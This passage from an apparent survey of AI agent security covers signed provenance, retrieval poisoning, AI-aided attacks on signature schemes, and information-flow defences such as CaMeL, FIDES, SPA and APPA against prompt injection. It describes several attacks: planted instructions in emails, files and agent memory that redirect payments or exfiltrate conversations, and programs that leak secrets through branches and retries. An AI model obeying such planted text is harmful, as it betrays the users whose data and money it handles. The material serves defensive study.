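- a declared level of human supervision, from 0 (AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it) to 3 (a person wrote it without AI)
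- links to the sources the page draws on, each with its own certificate

For example, an agent might read on a travel site that a museum closes on Mondays. The site's certificate links to a tourist board's page, and that page's certificate links to the museum's website. The agent can check all three signatures and trace the claim to the museum. If the chain contained only AI-written pages, the agent could give the claim less weight.

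The chain shows which sources a publisher declared, but not whether it reported them correctly. A publisher can also sign a false supervision level. Bandara and colleagues accept this, but point out that a signature makes the lie traceable to the publisher. Revoking the publisher's key would then remove trust from all its pages. Somebody would still have to discover the lie and decide that it justified revoking the key.

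Adoption is the larger problem. Publishers have little reason to sign pages until agents prefer signed ones, and agents can't require signatures while few pages have them. Bandara and colleagues propose making the new format optional at first, then standard alongside ordinary web pages, and finally the main format for agents. They expect publishing systems to generate both versions from the same stored article, which would keep the extra work small.

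Publishers who rely heavily on AI still seem to have little incentive to participate honestly. Agents and search engines would rank unreviewed AI text below other pages, so these publishers would do better by not taking part or by lying about their supervision level. Careful publishers would gain more, but only if enough agents checked.

### Hostile text with a valid signature

Authentic sources could mislead an agent even if every page and email were signed. For example, the attacker who planted the resignation letter did not need to forge a sender.

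People also sign other people's words. If a colleague forwards an email that contains planted instructions, the colleague's signature covers the instructions too.

The same problem affects retrieval stores, which are collections of documents that software searches for relevant passages to add to a model's context. In a poisoning attack, someone gets a misleading document into the collection. At the bakery, an attacker with one employee's stolen password might add a page to the internal wiki with "new bank details" for the flour mill. The attacker can word the page to match what the purchasing agent will search for, so one false page may be enough to mislead the agent, even among thousands of accurate ones.

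If the store hashes or signs each document on arrival, the false page will pass every later check, because nobody has altered it since. A safer design keeps the original author's signature and accepts each kind of fact only from the people responsible for it. If the bakery accepted bank details only with the finance department's signature, the stolen wiki password would be useless for this attack. An attacker could still succeed if someone in finance believed a forged letter and signed the new details.

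Authors' signatures also help after an attack, because once the bakery finds one poisoned page, it can look for everything else signed with the same key.

### Cross-checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* recommends signing sensor data and checking several input channels against one another. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why signatures alone would not be enough. In 2018, a faulty sensor led an automated flight-control system to push a plane's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but the system relied on only one at a time.

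The bad readings came from the real sensor, so they could have carried a valid signature. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the fault. Boeing's redesigned system compares them and doesn't activate if they differ too much.

Two sources can reveal an error but not which of them is wrong, so the system has to stop or ask a person. Three sources allow a majority vote. Suppose an agent puts a yes-or-no question to three websites, and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is wrong is

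3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three sites are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three copied the answer from the same place, they are right or wrong together, and the error rate is still 10%. If they share a source for half of all questions, the error rate is 6.4%.

Sources often look more independent than they are. Several news sites may reprint one press release, and ice may block two identical sensors at once. One attacker can also run three websites, and valid signatures from their domains don't show who owns them. Signed source chains could reveal a shared origin if the publishers declare it.

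For important decisions, it is safer to check through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control. If a letter gives new bank details for the mill, the bakery should confirm them by calling the number already in its records, not the one in the letter.

### Replacing a signature scheme

All these uses of signatures assume that nobody can sign without the private key. In 2026, that assumption weakened for some old keys. RSA, one of the most widely used signature schemes, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. In early September, someone factored an 862-bit number, the largest factored until then from a well-known set of RSA challenges. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number sixteen days later.

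An attacker may be able to forge an RSA signature without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and reduces the estimated security of larger keys in some uses. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made forging 1,024-bit signatures cheaper. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Web certificates stopped using 1,024-bit RSA over a decade ago, but an agent may still come across such keys on old documents and devices. Its harness should reject them.

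A large enough quantum computer would break the larger RSA keys too, so NIST has standardized post-quantum schemes meant to resist one. Many of these rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and AI has begun to find weaknesses in lattice schemes as well. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack, developed with its model Claude Mythos Preview, that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. Halving the effective key size reduces the work needed to break a scheme from, for example, 2^128 steps to 2^64.

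In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the type used in NIST's signature standard ML-DSA. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

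A separate discovery made the advice more urgent. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had found problems affecting some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*, The Record). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch faster, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. A British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

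In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) writes that the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Researchers have had less time to attack them, so switching also carries some risk. It is therefore sensible to design systems that can switch again. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains that this matters because better attacks could make an entire mechanism obsolete.

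Programmers can prepare by keeping the cryptography separate from the rest of an application, so that they can replace it without rewriting everything. Signed documents need some further precautions:

- The recipient's own policy should determine which schemes are acceptable. If the document could determine this, a forger would choose the weakest scheme available.
- Signers can use an old and a new scheme together during the transition. If recipients require both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes.
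- Archives should add a new timestamp with a stronger scheme before the old one fails. Later, a forger may be able to imitate an old signature, but won't be able to show that the document existed before the scheme broke.

A June 2026 executive order gives US organizations until 2031 to move signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum schemes, a year later than the deadline for encryption keys. The extra year is reasonable because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, whereas a forged signature only fools recipients who still accept the old scheme. But the NSA warns that organizations that buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may have to replace hardware at high cost. This could include cameras and sensors with a signature scheme built into the chip, since changing the scheme may require replacing the whole device.

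## Keeping untrusted data from steering actions

Knowing where a document came from protects an agent only if something limits what the document can influence. Information-flow control sets such limits. Software labels each piece of data, computes labels for everything derived from it, and checks the labels before a tool call takes effect. This doesn't require detecting whether a text contains an attack.

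### Biba's rule and Denning's lattice

Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity rule forbids low-integrity data from influencing actions that require higher-integrity inputs. It mirrors an older rule for secrets, which forbids sensitive data from flowing to places that lack clearance for it. Dorothy Denning showed in 1976 how to express such rules with a lattice, an ordered set of labels in which any two have a single combined label.

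Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, put both rules into one condition. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*),

where *C* is the level of confidentiality and *I* the level of integrity. The destination must have clearance for data as secret as the source, and the source must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

A value made from several inputs is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *t* is its trust level. Two labels combine as follows:

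(*R*, *t*) with (*R′*, *t′*) gives (*R* ∩ *R′*, min(*t*, *t′*)).

Combining data can therefore remove readers or lower trust, but never the reverse.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read an email from Carl, who works at another company. The email contains a planted request for a price file that only Ana and her colleague Ben may read.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of everything the model has read |
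|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | (everyone, trusted) | (everyone, trusted) |
| The assistant reads Carl's email | ({Ana, Carl}, untrusted) | ({Ana, Carl}, untrusted) |
| It opens the price file | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) | ({Ana}, untrusted) |

The assistant then tries to send the file to Carl. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks for such a call. A consequential action must come from a trusted context, and every recipient must be permitted to read the data. This call fails both checks. The second check alone would limit what the assistant's actions could leak, but it would not stop planted text from choosing those actions.

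If Ana had asked the assistant to send the file to Ben before it opened Carl's email, the call would have passed. Once the assistant has opened the email, the same harmless call fails, because the label covers everything the model has read. This effect, called label spread, is the main practical problem with the method, since almost everything in a long session ends up untrusted.

Finer labels help a little. A mail server can often authenticate the sender's address, so software can trust that field while distrusting the body of the message. A valid signature from the person responsible for a fact can also justify labeling that fact as more trustworthy. Meta's Agents Rule of Two is similar but coarser, since it applies to a whole session instead of to individual pieces of data.

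### Attackers who adapt

Developers more often try to make the model itself resist attacks. They train it to do so, mark outside text (a technique called spotlighting) or add detectors, which are models that look for attacks. An adaptive attacker studies such a defence and rewords the attack to get past it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences, including spotlighting. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that attacks succeeded in 100% of attempts against a combination of two methods for teaching models to separate instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences of this kind, partly because they evaded earlier defences for image classifiers. It recommends treating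 the model as something that may misbehave, the way an operating system treats an ordinary program.

Detectors can also make agents less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 32.0% of its tasks under attack with one detector, down from 60.9% without it.

A check of a text's source label gives the same result for every version of an attack, because rewording doesn't change where the text came from. The surrounding system can still have weaknesses. *ROPE* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on several defences, including PFI, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. The attack succeeded 1.3% and 3.2% of the time on two commercial models and 8.8% on the open model Qwen3-235B.

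That test and most of those below use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. The attacker's text is in the data the agent reads. Each run gets separate scores for whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

The AgentDojo benchmark is now dated. *Indirect Prompt Injections* shows that some of its attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay, so even a perfect agent would fail. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current leading models resist its standard attacks without any defence. A score of zero successful attacks is therefore weak evidence now, and the figures for completed tasks are often more informative.

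### Splitting the work between two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the design that most later ones build on. A privileged model processes the user's request and calls tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without receiving its contents.

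The pattern has a flaw that, according to Willison, a later system called CaMeL addresses. If a user asks the system to "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes, and text planted there can make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it followed the right plan.

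CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, handles the request like this:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program before anything untrusted arrives.
2. An interpreter runs the program, and the quarantined model extracts the address and the name of the document.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. It can refuse to send the document to an address that has no right to it.

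Planted text can't add a step to CaMeL's program. ToolFence also plans before reading, but CaMeL has no reviewer who can extend the plan halfway through. CaMeL's design assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy and that someone has written a correct policy for every tool.

Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026). With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed attack runs. When there was no attack, CaMeL finished 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 37.5% of the tasks.

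The fixed plan therefore provided most of the protection. In about two-thirds of the pairings of a user's task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task. The exception was when the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL then wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents could determine which branch ran.

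### Labels on the planner's context

A plan written in advance can't adapt to what the agent finds. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop of tool calls but labels the planning model's context by how trusted it is. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable on without reading it or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the contents itself, but the context then becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks consequential actions.

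Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, which go into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether any of them proposes a meeting. The software accepts only yes or no.
3. The planning model opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
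5. The planning model creates the event from the second variable without opening it.

The answer in step 3 comes from untrusted text, so a strict rule would block the event. But a yes-or-no answer is a single bit, too small to hold an instruction, so an operator can reasonably allow it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) relies on the same idea. An attacker can still cause a false yes, which would create an event for a meeting that doesn't exist.

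Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without using restricted answers of this kind. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

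The second row shows the loss from label spread, and the third shows how much of that loss the variables recover. In travel, the variables made the result worse, because the policy allowed many travel tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel figure to 68%.

By the researchers' count, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo scored three attacks on FIDES as successes, but the researchers judged these to be scoring errors or actions the policy meant to allow. Without the checks, FIDES still hid the text, which reduced the number of successful attacks to 21, about as many as succeeded against the best defence that offers no guarantee.

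### Instructions that wait in memory

If labels disappear at the end of a session, an agent with memory can later act on untrusted data that is no longer labeled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which text in a document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

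In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. Their system, SPA, stores Monday's result with its label, and Tuesday's planning model receives only a description of the result, not its contents. The model writes a complete plan, and software traces every flow of data through the plan before any tool runs. A payment to an account number from an untrusted invoice fails the check, even if the number is correct.

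SPA extends the labels to decisions. If a plan pays a bill only when an email describes it as urgent, the payment gets the email's low-trust label, even though no words from the email appear in the payment order.

On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4-nano, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with label checks off and 29.0% with them on. The checks rejected about half of all plans and stopped four of 949 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, turning the checks on reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%.

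As with CaMeL, SPA greatly reduced the amount of useful work done, for a tiny measured gain in security. The gain was small partly because the benchmark's attacks were not designed for agents with memory. When Girrens and Wang let the planning model read stored contents directly, which should have been dangerous, attack success rose only to 0.6%. They conclude that these attacks barely test the danger SPA was built to address.

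### Getting out of a blocked state

Because labels only become more restrictive, an agent whose call fails for lack of trust can't fix the problem by reading more. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for their system, APPA, and then define what can help:

| Way out | How it works |
|---|---|
| A ruling | A person or program with limited powers approves one exact call, once, and the label stays as it was |
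| A transformation | Reviewed software produces a safer version of the data, for example with personal details removed |
| A child branch | A temporary copy of the agent reads the risky data and returns only a form with fixed fields |

Suppose a support agent has to read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. Reading the tracker directly would make the agent's context untrusted and block the update. Instead, a child branch reads the tracker and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component, with the severity and component chosen from fixed lists. APPA then discards the child's context. The child starts with its parent's label, so an agent can't use a child branch to avoid restrictions on secrets it has already read.

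The fixed form keeps instructions out of a child agent's report, but a child agent fooled by untrusted data can still report the wrong severity. The operator therefore has to decide whether to trust the values in the form.

APPA also checks each call twice. Before the call, it calculates the label the call would produce and checks that. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step, such as one in its tests that emails a confidential ledger, because the context may still look harmless just before the call. APPA then checks the actual result before the model sees it. The first check is reliable only if the tool's declared behaviour is accurate.

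Across three models and two kinds of prompt, APPA completed 64% to 77% of the 24 tasks in AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% of the 20 simulated office tasks in Bench-Corp. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. With enforcement turned off, 30% to 40% of attacks on Bench-Corp succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna depended on APPA's recovery features for most of the work it completed on Bench-Corp. Its completion rate there fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without suggested ways out.

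Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let attacks through. But Kravchenko and colleagues configured both versions themselves, and the policies left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general.

### Two leaks and a proof

It is easy to overlook a path when tracking information. Garby and colleagues found that a program running in CaMeL could reveal whether a customer's balance is above some threshold:

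1. The program sets two variables, `rich` and `tmp`, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, it sets `tmp` to false.
3. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, it sends an email to the attacker.

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. For a rich customer, the program skips the change to `rich` in step 3, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret. The program then sends the email, which reveals that the customer is rich.

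The second leak is in the loop that reruns failed programs, which CaMeL's information tracking doesn't cover. Whether a check blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps trying could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved that every program in the language has a property called noninterference. Roughly, changing data that an observer isn't allowed to see can't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except for whether the program finishes. Likewise, changing untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of trusted results, with the same exception. The proof is machine-checked in Lean and covers the software that runs the agent.

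An agent in LLMbda can't learn from errors on real data without picking up untrusted labels, so it first practises its plan in a made-up world. Before it reads anything from outside, the agent may also add an explicit instruction to the plan to endorse a value, which means raising the value's integrity label. Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee but not the confidentiality guarantee.

The agent completed 65% to 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Because there were only 16 different tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file because the user's request required it.

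*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses an existing language, Haskell, to provide similar protection. The agent writes Haskell programs, and before each one runs, the type checker rejects it if it could break the policy. This avoids building a new interpreter, but strict rules still reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. According to Garby and colleagues, the system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without flow rules and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its rules on.

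| System | What it guarantees | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Planted text can't add steps to the plan, and every call meets its tool's policy | The tool policies and the interpreter |
| FIDES | Untrusted text can't trigger consequential calls, and data can't pass directly to people who may not read it | The labels, the policies and any exceptions for short answers |
| SPA | The same, and also for decisions and stored data | The labels and policies |
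| APPA | No call goes ahead against the rules without a specific, recorded exception | The tool descriptions and whoever grants exceptions |
| LLMbda | Noninterference, except where a program explicitly endorses something | The labels and endorsements |

All five can still produce a wrong answer. For example, an email can cause the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary, and the agent will deliver it without breaking any rule.

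### Tasks that follow someone else's instructions

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. It does in 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Biba's rule forbids this, so a system that enforces it must refuse these tasks unless someone endorses the file.

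In Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, the agent can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia also shows the planning model the labels, so that the model can avoid opening untrusted data needlessly.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that must ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES but needed about half as many human decisions (19.2 versus 36.8 across the benchmark).

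These tests assumed that the user always decides correctly. If an attacker adds an eleventh item to an email that lists ten, a user who endorses the email also endorses the added item. Approving each item separately would be tedious, but it would show the user the extra action before it happened.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes endorsements much narrower. When an automatic build fails, a coding agent can legitimately use the log to identify which file to fix. Text in the log should not be able to determine the tool, mark the change as approved or trigger a second change. In this scheme, a validated file path from the log can fill only the path field of one call. Each call needs authority for its protected fields, for its exact effect (such as the precise code change) and for running at all. All three must refer to the same recorded action, so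 an attacker can't reuse an approval for something else.

No unauthorized action got through in 400 coding tasks, and the agent completed 231 of them. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the agent wasn't authorized to produce the effect, and 35 because an authorized action didn't solve the task. Security was therefore only part of the reason for the low completion rate. On AgentDojo, the agent safely completed the task in 199 of 720 runs, but that total combines six test conditions, some without the full protection.

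### Influence without copied words

An attacker may also learn something from what the agent chooses to do. If an agent emails a clinic only when a medical file contains a certain diagnosis, anyone who sees that it sent an email can guess the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis isn't in the email. FIDES doesn't prevent this, and Costa and colleagues argue that a strict rule against it would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. SPA and LLMbda do track how data influences the agent's choice of actions, which is one reason SPA rejects so many plans.

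The same difficulty arises when people investigate an incident. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that searches an agent's logs for untrusted text that influenced an action. It looks for paraphrases as well as copies and follows data through memory from one session to the next. If it finds no copied content, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action.

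On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for a baseline based on FIDES. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The baseline followed only known routes between tools. In one scenario, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an attacker, and the baseline didn't link the search result to the call that sent the research. FIDES itself would have blocked that call if the model had opened the search result, because the whole context would have been untrusted. NeuroTaint is better at explaining what happened, but it can't stop an attack because it runs afterwards.

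### How far this answers the trilemma

Raghavan and Schneier's trilemma of speed, intelligence and security is based on the premise that AI can't do the checking. These designs are built on the same premise, so ordinary software does the checking. It compares labels almost instantly because it doesn't have to understand the text.

That is enough for some tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent comments or votes on posts while other users' posts try to hijack it. Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for any approval. The agent could work out every step from the user's request, so it never needed to open what other users had written. It took about as many steps as an undefended agent and completed at least as many tasks with each of four models, probably because the planted text never distracted it.

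If the steps depend on a stranger's text, the system faces the trilemma again. It can refuse the task, wait for a person to endorse the text, or endorse it automatically and sometimes pay the wrong account. A better model can waste fewer steps and open fewer variables, as o1 did, but it can't make an untrusted file trustworthy. In AgentDojo, the share of tasks that depend on untrusted text in this way ranges from 5% to 44%, depending on the setting. Those shares reflect the benchmark designers' choices, and none of these studies measured how common such tasks are in the work people give to agents.

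## Software bills of materials for AI agents

Several of the systems in the last section are only as reliable as their descriptions of an agent's tools, so someone has to know which tools and other components the agent contains. The standard record of components in conventional software is the software bill of materials (SBOM). CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 other US and foreign agencies, defines an SBOM as a nested inventory of a program's components, the components inside those, and so on.

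An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions, memory and permissions, which an ordinary SBOM can leave out. Governments and researchers have proposed extended inventories to cover them, but no version has become standard.

### Finding a flaw in a nested inventory

Suppose a company's invoice assistant reads files through an MCP server. Part of the assistant's SBOM might look like this:

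- Invoice assistant 3.0
  - File server 1.2.1
    - PDF reader 5.4
      - Compression library 1.9

The people who installed the assistant may never have heard of the compression library. If researchers announce a flaw in it, the inventory helps as follows:

1. The announcement gives the flaw an identifier and names the affected versions, in this case everything before 2.0.
2. The company's software searches its stored SBOMs for the library. It finds an affected version in the invoice assistant, a web shop and a backup program.
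3. The software looks up what each supplier has stated about the flaw. Suppliers publish these statements in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which indicates whether a known flaw matters in a particular product.
4. The web shop is not affected, because it never runs the flawed part of the library. The backup program has a fix in its latest version. The invoice assistant is affected, because a malicious PDF could exploit the flaw.
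5. The company updates the backup program and disconnects the file server until a fix arrives.

The company can also stop worrying about every program whose SBOM doesn't mention the library, as long as those SBOMs are complete.

The VEX step saves a lot of work. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in an SBOM's components can't be exploited in the product itself. After a serious flaw was discovered in Log4j, a widely used logging library, security teams spent a lot of time on systems where it turned out to be harmless. But VEX covers only flaws that already have an identifier, and a tool description that misleads a model usually won't have one.

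SPDX and CycloneDX are the two most widely used SBOM formats. Both are open, machine-readable standards, so one company's tools can search another company's inventory.

### What the 2026 minimum elements added

The US government published its first minimum elements in 2021. They had seven data fields: each component's supplier, name, version, identifiers and dependencies, plus the SBOM's author and date. The version of July 2026 keeps these in updated form and adds ten more:

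| New fields | What they add |
|---|---|
| Author signature | Shows who issued the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since |
| Component hash value and hash algorithm | Let a recipient check that a file is the one in the inventory |
| Component license | Shows the terms for using the component |
| Generation context | Shows whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a runnable program |
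| Tool name and tool version | Identify the software that generated the SBOM |
| SBOM version | Distinguishes a corrected SBOM from earlier ones |
| Data format name and format version | Tell other software how to read the SBOM |

The generation context matters because an inventory made from source code may differ from what ends up in the finished program.

The 2021 version called for only top-level dependencies. In the example, the SBOM could have listed the file server alone, and the company would have missed the compression library. The new version calls for every component at every level. It also calls for SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, and to issue a new SBOM with each software release.

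A signed SBOM can still be incomplete. CISA suggests that recipients analyse the finished program to look for components that the author left out.

As an exception, an SBOM may omit files that aren't code. An agent's instructions and many skills are ordinary text, so an SBOM can meet the minimum without mentioning the text that directs the agent. Configuration files that affect security are optional. CISA's guidance adds no fields specifically for AI and refers readers to a separate list from the G7.

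### The G7 list for AI systems

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, published that list in May 2026 with the European Commission. It recommends 50 elements, in seven clusters, on top of an ordinary SBOM:

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when and with what software |
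| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components, the data flows between them and the intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, hash, producer, training methods and known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the data came from, how sensitive it is and who may use it |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications and where to find known vulnerabilities |
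| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Models and datasets account for 23 of the 50 elements. The list is much thinner on the other things that determine what an agent does:

| Part of the agent | How the G7 list covers it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | No element |
| Memory | No element, although databases are an example of a system component |
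| Tools | Examples under system components and infrastructure, with outside services as an example under data flow |
| Permissions | "Access controls" are an example of a safeguard, but no element records what the agent may do with each tool |

The examples are only illustrations, so a producer could follow the list and leave out every permission. Two agents with the same model and the same email tool could have identical inventories, even if one is allowed to email only colleagues and the other anyone.

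The working group considered including an element for how autonomous a system is, which it acknowledged could help people assess the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently. The list will probably change as AI develops, according to the French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

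### An entry for an MCP file server

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes an agent bill of materials that fills some of these gaps. It extends an SBOM with the agent's model, its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer or operator), its starting memory and its tools. Chu's sample entry describes an MCP file server:

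| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | `file-manager-mcp` | Identifies the server |
| `version` | `1.2.1` | Lets software match the server with announced flaws |
| `sha256` | `a3f9...` | Shows whether the installed file is the listed one |
| `permissions` | `read:/data`, `write:/tmp` | Records where the server may read and write |
| `manifest_sig` | A digital signature | Shows who signed the manifest, the server's description of itself, and that nobody has changed it since |
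| `last_audit` | `2025-03-01` | Gives the date of the last security review |

Suppose a log shows that the server changed a file in `/data`, where its entry lists read-only access. Anyone who compares the log with the entry can see that the server exceeded its recorded permissions, but only an enforced access rule could have stopped the change.

The review date is of limited use because the entry doesn't identify the version reviewed. If the maker released version 1.2.1 in April 2025, nobody had reviewed it when this entry was written.

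Chu requires a hash of the system prompt and a record of where the prompt came from. An investigator can then check whether someone changed the agent's instructions, even if the operator keeps the wording secret. A hash of the starting memory is optional, and it becomes less informative as the agent adds to its memory.

Chu provides a schema for these inventories and software that checks whether an inventory follows it, but leaves tools for generating inventories to future work.

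### Inventories for models, skills and servers

Other proposals differ in which parts of an agent they cover. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) records how developers made a model. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, which makes inventories of skills, and *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes an inventory for MCP servers. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) covers whole agents, as does *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program that generates inventories from source code.

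| Proposal | What it lists | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chu's agent bill of materials | Models, instructions, starting memory, tools and software packages | Has anyone changed the agent's instructions? |
| *AgentRiskBOM* | The agent's owner and purpose, model, tools, memory, delegation to other agents, and logs | Has the agent gained a tool or lost an approval step since the last release? |
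| TAIBOM | Training data, code, settings and the finished model | Which models did developers train on this dataset? |
| SkillFortify | Skills, in CycloneDX format | Which skills does the agent have? |
| Hao and Tan's Semantic MCP-BOM | Tool descriptions, risky arguments, safeguards and logging | Which tools accept any recipient? |
| AgentFlow | Agents, models, instructions, tools, memory and the links between them | Which agents can send email? |

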